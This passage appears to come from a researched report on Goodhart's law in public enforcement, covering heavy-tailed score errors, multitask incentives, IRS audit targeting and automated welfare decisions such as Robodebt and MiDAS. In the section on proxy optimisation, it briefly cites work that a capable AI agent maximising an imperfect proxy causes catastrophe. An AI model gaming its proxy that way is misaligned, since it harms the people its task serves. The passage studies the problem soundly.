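| Light | Heavy, and largest where harm is smallest | Strong: the average harm that inspectors find falls towards its minimum |

The strong case comes from one constructed example, in which harm follows an exponential distribution and the safest cases tend to have the largest errors. Something similar could happen if the newest and safest blocks had sensors that logged a fault whenever a door stuck. In the example, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected harm to about a quarter if the error's tail parameter is 3, and to about an eighth if it is 4. A larger parameter means a thinner tail, which makes a huge error very unlikely unless the harm is close to zero, so a huge score is stronger evidence that the flat is safe.

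El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" more loosely, for any case where score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. They found this with independent errors too. When the goal had an upper limit and the error followed a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), raising the threshold at first increased the expected value of the goal, then sharply reduced it to the level of random choice.

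El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selectivity for errors of this kind. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal, selecting a smaller fraction of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is roughly the top half of cases with a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14 per cent with 0.99. An agency would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1 per cent safely. The limit doesn't apply to normally distributed errors, and it may be far too strict when the goal also has a heavy tail. In one such example, the limit from the formula was about one case in 256, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw the harmful effect only at about one in four million.

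The remedy can be simple if the agency knows where the extreme errors come from. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the worst outcome in training language models. The inspectorate's data staff could likewise cap every score at 10. The 20 faulty records would then tie with the dangerous flats, and inspectors who visited 20 of the 120 tied flats at random would find about 17 dangerous ones instead of 0.2. A cap of 25 would not help, because the faulty records would still score highest.

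### When a proxy is still worth optimising

An agency gains by optimising a proxy as long as the cases that move up the list are, on average, worse than the cases they displace. With normal errors, this holds however selective the agency becomes. With the faulty records, it holds as the inspectorate narrows its list from 10,000 flats to 120, but not below 120.

An agency shouldn't reject a proxy merely because it is imperfect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result about AI agents, which it calls Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximising an imperfect proxy, but the same proxy can produce results better than the status quo if the agent's designers limit its capabilities enough. The proof establishes that a safe limit exists, but not what that limit would be for a housing inspectorate.

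*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal is hard to describe mathematically and the distribution of the error is therefore unknown. The paper is about general-purpose AI systems meant to satisfy human preferences. The inspectorate's problem is easier because it can send someone to look. If inspectors visited some flats from every part of the list, they could compare the harm they found with the scores and see roughly where higher scores stopped meaning greater harm. They could still miss very rare errors, and the result would be out of date once landlords or the housing stock had changed.

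### Tasks that compete for time

An error-free measure can also do damage if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. In it, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks, and the worker decides how much effort to put into each. The employer sees only noisy signals of some of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those signals.

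In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it between tasks, so she spends each hour on the task that earns her the most. If one task earns a bonus and the employer cannot measure the other, even a small bonus will lead her to spend all her time on the task that earns it.

Suppose an inspector has 100 hours. A paperwork check takes 1 hour, closes one violation and prevents 0.1 units of harm. A full inspection takes 10 hours, closes one violation and prevents 5 units. If the council rewards closures, the inspector will do 100 paperwork checks, closing 100 violations and preventing 10 units of harm. If she serves the law's purpose of preventing harm, she will do 10 full inspections, closing 10 violations and preventing 50 units. Each hour she moves from inspections to paperwork closes 0.9 more violations and prevents 0.4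 fewer units of harm.

The council could award more points for a full inspection. At 10 points the inspector would earn the same per hour from either task, and at 11 she would do only full inspections. This fails if the council can't tell a full inspection from a rushed one by reading the report. Suppose she can rush an inspection in 2 hours, prevent 0.5 units of harm and file an identical report. She will then file 50 reports, earning 550 points instead of 110 and preventing 25 units of harm instead of 50.

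Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form has no bonus. Their example is a builder whose customer can easily measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it between tasks as their employer asks.

A bonus may still be worthwhile when tasks compete less for the inspector's time. She might earn it mostly by working longer hours, for example, and take only a little time from her inspections. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the bonus should be positive only if an extra hour on the measured task is worth more than the unmeasured work it displaces. An hour of paperwork prevents 0.1 units of harm and an hour of inspection prevents 0.5. If each extra hour of paperwork takes 6 minutes from inspections,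 the lost inspection time would have prevented 0.05 units, so the bonus does some good. If it takes 30 minutes, the lost time would have prevented 0.25 units, so the bonus does harm. The break-even point is 12 minutes. The case for a bonus is stronger when doing one task makes the other easier.

In the model, an employer also has remedies other than changing the pay. It can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and give strong incentives only in the first. A clerk might do all the paperwork checks for a bonus while inspectors receive a fixed salary. Or the employer can restrict the competing task. If the inspectorate capped each inspector's paperwork at 20 hours, an inspector who cared only about closures would do 20 checks and 8 full inspections. She would close 28 violations and prevent 42 units of harm.

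Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from business. They cite research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. Both patterns fit the model, but they could have other causes, and neither involves a public agency.

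A selection algorithm divides a limited number of visits among flats much as the inspector divides her hours, although it isn't paid. It gives no weight to a harm that doesn't affect its score, so the inspectorate must add that harm to the score or reserve some visits for it.

### What the models leave out

The models described here assume the goal is known and coherent. Manheim treats confusion about the goal as a separate cause of failure, and observes that when committee members want incompatible things, there may be no measure that correlates positively with all of their goals. The selection arithmetic also adds all harm into one total, so it doesn't show who is harmed or account for the burden on a landlord whom the software flags by mistake.

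Much of the mathematics describes a threshold that rises without limit, whereas an inspectorate may set its threshold at the top tenth of cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results involve no adversaries, and they leave open what happens when harm and error both have heavy tails and depend on each other. None of these papers measures the tails of the errors in a real agency's data, so a tax authority cannot learn from them whether its audit scores fall into the benign case or the strong one.

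The selection models also hold the cases fixed, but enforcement changes which cases the agency sees next. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger by simulating 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, scored with a measure that underestimated how far recommendations would shift the user's tastes. Across all versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best of the 100,000 reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider so simple a simulation compelling evidence about practice, but it shows how a measure can correlate well with the goal in testing and still lead to a very bad choice.

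### Questions to ask before using a measure

Asking the following questions can expose most of these problems while a measure is still a proposal. The last column gives answers that should worry the housing inspectorate.

| Question | Mechanism | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the errors compared with the real differences between cases? | Regressional | Nobody knows, because inspectors have only ever visited flats with high scores |
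| How large can the error in a single case be, and which cases have the largest errors? | Heavy tails | One tenant can add hundreds of complaints, or the safest blocks send the most automatic fault reports |
| Will the measure select cases unlike those that the agency used to build it? | Extremal | The top of the list consists of houses far older than any in the data |
| If the agency raised the figure directly, would harm fall? | Causal | More flats would have certificates, but nobody would have touched a boiler |
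| Who would gain from a better figure, and can they alter the data? | Adversarial | Landlords supply the photographs, and a good photograph saves them a visit |
| What would staff stop doing if they cared only about this figure? | Multitask | Full inspections, which take ten times as long as a paperwork check and count the same |
| Do the people who set the purpose agree on it? | Conflicting goals, which the models leave out | Councillors chose closures because they could not agree on what the inspectorate was for |

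## Choosing what a selection algorithm looks for

The designers of a selection algorithm have to decide what it should look for, and that decision can matter more than how accurately the algorithm finds it. Tax audits in the United States show this in unusual detail because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, also audits a small number of taxpayers at random. Researchers can therefore compare the people it chooses to audit with those it could have chosen.

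Most of the evidence concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a worker owes, the government pays out the difference. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the credit reaches about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. In 2014 a family with three or more children could receive up to $6,143. A taxpayer may count a child only if the two are related in one of several specified ways and live together for more than half the year. The government pays an estimated 25 per cent or so of the money improperly, and many observers blame the complicated rules. The law aims to pay families who qualify and to refuse those who don't.

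### How the Dependent Database picks returns

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the IRS selects these returns. Most of the selections come from a program called the Dependent Database. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), it works as follows:

1. A set of rules compares each tax return with other records. One source is a federal registry of child support orders and custody. Another, Kidlink, links children's Social Security numbers to those of their parents. If the records contradict the return, the program flags it.
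2. A scoring model estimates how likely an audit is to change each flagged return. The model in use from 2009 until 2024 drew on patterns in past audits. It had 44 rules that predicted a change, each with a confidence value.
3. The software ranks the flagged returns by score, and the IRS audits them from the top down until it reaches the number it has planned.

The IRS then writes to the taxpayer and asks for proof, such as evidence that a child lived at the address. It usually holds back the refundable credits until the audit ends.

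GAO found weaknesses at each step. Kidlink records only parents and children, so the IRS cannot use it to confirm directly that a grandmother may claim her grandson. In 2011 the IRS judged the custody registry too unreliable to justify denying credits without an ordinary audit, but continued to use it to choose whom to audit. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The scoring formula could also give a return a lower score than another that had triggered only some of the same rules. If the formula averaged the confidence of each rule, for example, a return that triggered one rule with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, while a return that also triggered a rule with a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.7.

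The IRS judged the program mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that end without altering the tax owed. This was sensible, because auditing someone who has done nothing wrong wastes an examiner's time and puts the taxpayer through weeks of worry. The IRS therefore treats a low rate as a sign of both efficiency and fairness. Federal law forbids it to judge individual employees, but not programs, by enforcement results. When officials plan how many audits of each type to carry out, they can also consider the money at stake, the time an audit takes and the share of taxpayers who reply, but in recent years they have planned to maximise the money.

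### Unanswered letters as successes

The no-change rate depends on what the IRS counts as a change. GAO found that changes included "default" audits, which the IRS closes because the taxpayer has not replied, has not sent enough proof or has never signed the final report. Between the 2017 and 2022 fiscal years, 25 to 36 per cent of the Dependent Database's audits ended because the taxpayer did not reply. When the IRS is holding a refund, a taxpayer who does not reply loses the credit, and the IRS records the audit as having found an error.

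Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people in one group, and the next year instead audits 1,000 people in a group whose members reply less often. About 60 per cent of defaults in the 2023 fiscal year came from people who did not reply, and the last row assumes that share for both groups.

| Invented result | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 150 |
| Default | 500 | 650 |
| Confirmed change | 300 | 200 |
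| No-change rate as the IRS counts it | 20% | 15% |
| No-change rate without any defaults | 40% | 43% |
| No-change rate without the people who did not reply | 29% | 25% |

The headline rate improves from 20 to 15 per cent, although examiners confirm a third fewer errors. Without defaults, the rate worsens slightly. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate all three rates. The example shows that relying on the last of them alone would be risky, because it still counts sending the wrong documents as an error and so improves along with the headline rate.

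Whether the move was a mistake depends on how many of the people who defaulted had filed correct returns. If the share is the same in both groups, the move is harmful only when that share exceeds one in three. If 10 per cent had filed correctly, the first group would contain 250 correct returns and the second 215, so the IRS would be right to prefer the second. If half had filed correctly, the numbers would be 450 and 475, and the second group would be the worse choice despite its better headline figure.

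Nobody has good figures for that share, because people who don't answer the IRS are hard to study. Officials told GAO that past research had not indicated that a large number of them were eligible for the EITC, but accepted that some probably were. GAO cites evidence that people on low incomes move more often, and are more likely to have trouble reading English or to lack the bank records that would prove their case, all of which could keep eligible families from replying. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others, although officials estimated that non-response led to a similar overstatement of errors for both groups.

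The way the IRS counted defaults was a mistake from the start, because an unanswered letter doesn't prove that a return is wrong. It could become a Goodhart failure if the IRS used the resulting rate to choose its next cases, because it would then tend to select people who don't reply.

### Learning from past audits

The IRS uses past results this way. Its planning software uses earlier no-change, default and response rates for each type of case, and its old scoring model used past audits to predict which returns would end in a "change". In these records, a family that claimed somebody else's child looks the same as a family that moved and never got the letter. A model trained on these records may become good at finding people who don't reply.

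GAO warned that this could be happening but did not show that it was. The closest thing to a test is the pilot of a new scoring model, which the IRS began developing in 2020 and put into use in 2024. In the pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate than the old one, and a high share of the audits it selected ended in default. One would expect these results if the model had learned to predict who won't reply, but also if the people who don't reply are mostly people who can't justify their claims.

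Past audits would be misleading even if every taxpayer replied. The IRS learns whether a return is wrong only by auditing it, so it has no outcomes for the returns it didn't audit. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Imagine two groups of 10,000 taxpayers, each with 2,000 wrong returns. The IRS audits the 1,000 most suspicious returns in the first group and finds that 400 are wrong. In the second group it audits 50 returns at random and finds that 10 are wrong. A model trained only on these results would treat the first group as twice as risky (40 per cent against 20), although the two groups are equally compliant. If the IRS then moved more audits to the first group, it would collect still less evidence that could correct the model.

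Better records of defaults would not solve this, because they would still omit the missing cases. Random audits help because they provide outcomes for all kinds of taxpayers, including those the software would never choose. However, GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the IRS now uses artificial intelligence models to select even these audits, and that its controls do not fully meet GAO's standards for such systems.

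### Who gets audited

Elzayn and colleagues wanted to know whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, although neither they nor the IRS had records of taxpayers' race. They had about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and roughly 780,000 audits of those returns. To get around selective labels, they added nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

They therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, and used it to calculate the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method weighted each taxpayer by the probability and gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The other measured how steeply the audit rate rose with the probability and gave a gap of 1.34 points. The first method understates the gap if Black people face more audits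 than others with the same names and neighbourhoods, and the second overstates it if audits become more common as the probability rises, even among people of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues found that both conditions held in about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records, in which voters had reported their own race. They concluded that the true gap lay between the two estimates, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

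By the main calculation, some 70 to 73 per cent of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers comes from unequal audit rates among EITC claimants. By the lower estimate, the IRS audits 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of others. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants of every race at a higher rate than non-claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put the share due to unequal rates among claimants between 32 and 83 per cent.

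Black claimants did tend to underreport more tax, but this did not fully explain the difference in audit rates. When Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited the Black claimants more often. The researchers then examined what the selection software was looking for.

### Overclaimed credits or total underreported tax

A person who claims the EITC can get a return wrong by claiming too much credit, underreporting income, or both. Official documents describe the Dependent Database's task as finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. Elzayn and colleagues asked what would happen if the IRS looked for total underreported tax instead.

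They treated the random audits of EITC claimants as if they were the whole population, because these audits had established how much tax each person owed. They then ranked the returns in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45 per cent, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Two of the rankings used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used a model's predictions from information the IRS would have had when it chose its audits.

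| What the ranking looks for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Total underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

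Changing the target reverses the gap. Ranking by predicted credit overclaims produces rates close to the real ones, which suggests that this ranking approximates the confidential IRS process reasonably well.

The two targets lead to different people because a credit has a maximum value, whereas unreported income does not. Suppose a self-employed builder earns $150,000 but reports $20,000, and so appears to qualify for the EITC. His credit may be worth a few thousand dollars, but he owes far more in tax on the hidden income. A ranking by overclaimed credits leaves out most of what he owes and may put him below a mother who wrongly claimed three children. In the simulations, 80 per cent of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits included a wrongly claimed dependant. Among the returns with the most underreported tax in total, 86 per cent had underreported business income.

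Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns contained a wrongly claimed dependant, against 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. Family structure may be part of the reason, because unmarried people generally cannot claim a partner's child even if they help support the child. Claimants with very large amounts of hidden business income, however, were disproportionately not Black.

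The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS could rank claimants by the credits they had actually overclaimed, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points. Ranking them by predicted amounts makes it 1.75, and in the real audits it was 1.96. Prediction errors therefore seem to widen the gap, and incomplete records may be one cause of those errors. For example, the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are much more likely to lack information about the father.

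The Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and its audits account for 78.5 per cent of the gap among claimants. Because its share of the gap is barely larger than its share of the audits, these figures are weak evidence that automation itself is to blame. The comparison is rough, since the IRS also automates parts of its other selection programmes.

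### Whether tax is owed, or how much

A target can also be too narrow because it ignores the size of an error. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95 per cent chance of owing another $500 in tax, and a second has a 50 per cent chance of owing another $20,000. Software that predicts whether tax is owed will select the first, while software that predicts how much is owed will select the second, because the expected amounts are $475 and $10,000.

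Black, Elzayn and colleagues tested both approaches on random audits of taxpayers of all incomes in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Each model selected 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, about 1.1 million people a year, and an audit counted as "no change" if the taxpayer had underpaid by less than $200. The simple model in the table resembles the method the IRS has historically used. The others are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

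| What the model predicts | No-change rate | Underreported tax found | Cost of examiners' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax is owed (simple model) | 12.8% | $6.07 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Whether tax is owed (random forest) | 3.5% | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion |
| How much tax is owed (random forest) | 23.3% | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion |

An official who judged these models by their no-change rates would choose the random forest, which finds the least money. It achieved its 3.5 per cent no-change rate by concentrating on low- and middle-income taxpayers and selecting nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Yet in the random audits, the share of taxpayers who underreported rose with income, and the average amount underreported was largest in the top tenth.

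Raising the extra revenue would also mean auditing more compliant people. At a no-change rate of 23.3 per cent, the IRS would audit about 260,000 people a year who owed little or nothing more, compared with about 40,000 at 3.5 per cent. Somebody has to judge whether another $7 billion justifies auditing an additional 220,000 compliant people.

Black and colleagues also tried to correct the first random forest with standard algorithmic fairness techniques, such as requiring equal audit rates across income groups. These techniques reduced the tax found to between $0.53 billion and $2.75 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners for audit. Having the model predict amounts shifted audits towards high incomes more than these techniques did, and it raised revenue.

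It is less clear that the no-change rate explains the racial gap among EITC claimants. In an early version of their paper, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed minimising that rate among the policies that tend to increase audits of Black taxpayers. The 2024 version emphasises the targeting of credits and finds no sign that the gap depends on whether software predicts the chance of an overclaimed credit or the amount overclaimed.

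### The case for the narrower target

The IRS has practical reasons to look for overclaimed credits. It can usually check by post whether a child lived with a taxpayer, whereas an examiner who suspects hidden business income may have to go through a year of accounts. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that examiners' time costs an average of $23.09 for an ordinary EITC return and $369.70 for one with substantial business income. If the IRS selected returns by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit overclaims, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. At those costs, the average audit would rise from about $33 to about $345.

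If Congress paid for the extra examiners, switching to the costlier audits would be a bargain, since each additional $312 would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. But with a fixed budget, the IRS would have to do fewer audits. About $33,500 pays for 1,000 of the cheaper audits, which would find about $6 million at $5,952 each, or 97 of the costlier ones, which would find about $1 million at $10,164 each. The IRS would choose the 97 most promising cases, so they would find more than the average, but they would have to find about six times the average to match the cheaper audits.

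Black and colleagues reached a similar result for taxpayers of all incomes. When they selected audits purely for the return on each dollar spent, nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes. By contrast, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 from taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes and $5 from those in the bottom half. Both findings may be right, because the cheapest audits of low-income taxpayers can return much more per dollar than the typical one.

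Preventing wrong payments is also a legitimate policy aim. Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, and the IRS must submit an annual plan for reducing them. Others press it to do more. Accounting Today's *IRS tightens filters to screen refundable credits for fraud* reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax identified 774,559 returns with potentially ineligible EITC claims, worth more than $668.8 million in refunds. That is almost as many returns as the IRS audited in total for the 2014 tax year. The IRS declined to review them all, saying it had to balance its resources.

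Elzayn and colleagues reply that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreporting. The cost figures also exclude an audit's effects on the taxpayer. Freezing a refund may cost the IRS $23 in examiners' time, but it can leave a family without money for rent.

As a cheaper compromise, the IRS could keep its present mix of simple and complex returns and rank the returns within each kind by total underreported tax. In the simulations, this selected more Black taxpayers than an unrestricted switch would, but fewer than the IRS selects now.

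### What the IRS has changed

The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in 2024. Besides calculating the no-change rate in three ways, GAO asked it to:

- judge the Dependent Database by further measures, such as the revenue it protects;
- review all the data and assumptions behind its selection algorithms;
- check those algorithms for demographic bias;
- test the reliability of the custody registry and Kidlink;
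- write guidance on using research about fairness when it plans audits.

In July 2026 GAO still listed all six recommendations as open. Its latest progress notes were from January 2025, when the IRS said it had started to consider revenue as well as the no-change rate and would present the three rates at a review in June 2025. GAO had not yet confirmed that the IRS had started to consider revenue. A recommendation may therefore still be open because GAO has not finished checking, even if the IRS has acted on it.

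The IRS has also said it will do fewer postal audits focused on the EITC. In a pilot, its new scoring model selected largely different returns from the old one, so the gap measured for 2014 may be larger or smaller today.

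## Turning a legal test into an automated decision

The IRS's software chooses whom to audit, and an examiner then decides whether the return is wrong. In some agencies, software also makes the second decision. Its programmers have to translate a legal test into conditions a computer can check, and they often rely on data the agency already has. The software can then end up checking what is convenient to measure instead of whether the legal test is met. Even a speed limit, which looks like one of the easiest laws to translate, gives programmers trouble.

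### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in automating traffic law. They combined speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius with realistic speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes them as computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, who had two weeks for the task.

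The researchers told one group of students to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Beyer (2023) reports in *Can We Harness AI?* that the letter group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, while the intent group issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. These figures are presumably averages, since each student wrote a separate program. Individual programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

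Much of the difference depends on how long a single offence lasts, which mattered little when an officer took one reading with a speed gun. Suppose a driver stays slightly over the limit for five minutes. A program that treats every reading as an offence will issue 300 tickets if the sensor takes a reading each second, but 30 for the same driving if it takes one every ten seconds. An agency that judged the program by tickets issued would prefer the faster sensor.

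The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to forgive. On hills, the car went over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control at the limit. Practical Ethics distinguishes between a program that gets a fact wrong and one that leaves out discretion people might want to keep. A program that issued a ticket for each high reading was correct that the car was speeding, but it left out the discretion to forgive it.

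*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that designers of enforcement software must settle every question of context in advance. It adds that automating one stage creates pressure to automate the next. For example, if cameras detect more offences than officers can review, the agency has a reason to automate the review too. The paper accepts that automated enforcement can be more consistent and reduce abuses of discretion.

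The experiment covered a single drive, and the students had no legal training, so an agency's programmers might do better. The students themselves had little faith in their programs, and most told the researchers they would not want such systems to monitor their own driving.

Benefit laws raise harder questions than a speed limit does. Each of the following systems used a signal that was easier to obtain than an answer to the legal question.

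| System | What the law asked | What the software used |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | How much did this person earn in each fortnight on benefit? | A year's income from tax records, spread evenly |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Did this person mean to deceive the agency? | A mismatch between records, and the response to a questionnaire |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Is cancelling the payment an appropriate response to this person's failure? | An entry recording a failure without a reasonable excuse |
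| Medicaid work reporting, Arkansas | Did this person work enough hours this month, or qualify for an exemption? | A report that the person filed through a website |

### Annual income as fortnightly income

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's earnings. The welfare department also received annual income figures from the tax office. Before Robodebt, when these figures didn't match the reported earnings, officials asked employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they could not, software spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

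Suppose Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while receiving it. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

1. Anna's tax record shows 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000 for the year.
2. The software divides this by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.
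3. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of A$900, so she should have received only A$100.
4. She received A$550, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She actually owes nothing.

The tax office's figure is correct, and the software's fortnightly figures add up to it, so a check of the totals would find no error. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people who move in and out of work, which is a common reason to need a benefit.

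Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Suppose Ben spends the whole year on benefit and hides a single payment of A$2,600 for a fortnight's work. That averages A$100 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt, although he should have received no benefit in the fortnight he earned it.

The government judged the scheme largely by its savings and included expected savings in its budgets before recovering any money. In July 2023, a Royal Commission reported that the scheme had been expected to save nearly A$4.8 billion, but had saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million. While the scheme was running, a false debt added as much to the savings figure as a real one unless the person successfully challenged it.

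The averaging was a mistake rather than a Goodhart failure, because it had never been possible to tell from annual income what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. Recipients, welfare lawyers and some tribunal members later objected too, but the department did not appeal when it lost at the tribunal, so the rulings attracted little attention. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging was unlawful.

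By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The Commission called the scheme's automation, which removed the human element, "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

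Under a 2020 settlement, the government refunded or cancelled debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. Claimants sought more after the Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

### Fraud without intent in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Claimants can receive too much money through an honest mistake, so state law treats an overpayment as fraud only if the claimant meant to mislead the agency.

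MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. According to claimants who later sued, it also spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, which could produce a false mismatch, just as averaging did for Anna. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire due in about ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant did not reply, or chose an answer the programmers had treated as a sign of intent, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The IRS's postal audits also count a missing reply against the taxpayer.

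The agency demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a false finding of a $1,000 overpayment could create a debt of more than $5,000. It took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. The penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration, so a false finding could improve its finances as much as a true one.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and withdrew 93 per cent of the fraud findings. Robert Charette reported the results of a fuller review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 findings the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which an official had taken some part.

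The error rate was almost twice as high without an official, which is some evidence that automation makes errors worse. But the officials may have handled different kinds of cases, and an error rate of 44 per cent even with their involvement suggests that the process itself was at fault. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it does not show how much real fraud MiDAS missed.

Some claimants first learned that the agency had accused them of fraud when it took their tax refunds. Legal clinics took up their cases, and a group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015. That year the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

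### When "must" became "may" in Australia

An automated decision can be based on correct facts and still be unlawful if the system leaves out part of the legal test. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised people on income support for failing to complete tasks such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. Outsourced employment service providers set most of these tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits.

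People receive a demerit when they miss a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their obligations. If it decides they can, they enter a penalty zone, where the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. A third failure ends the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law said the government "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet the obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum said this would let officials withhold a penalty that would have no practical effect or would be inappropriate. One example was a person who missed a morning appointment but attended later that day. After the change, an official who rejected someone's excuse also had to decide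 whether cancelling the payment was appropriate.

The agencies did not change the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the officials did not consider the new question either. DEWR had believed the amendment merely described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording.

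Neither agency's quality checks caught the error. Any check that compared cancellations with the old rules would have passed them, because the software was applying those rules correctly. DEWR eventually identified the problem itself, but the Ombudsman criticised how long it took to act. DEWR's secretary paused the cancellations in July 2024 and told the Ombudsman about them in December. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organisation, raised its own concerns.

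The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Some texts, including IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, mistakenly give 9,642 people because the Ombudsman's earlier report had a footnote mark, 2, directly after 964. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but only about 16 per cent of people in the employment programme. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

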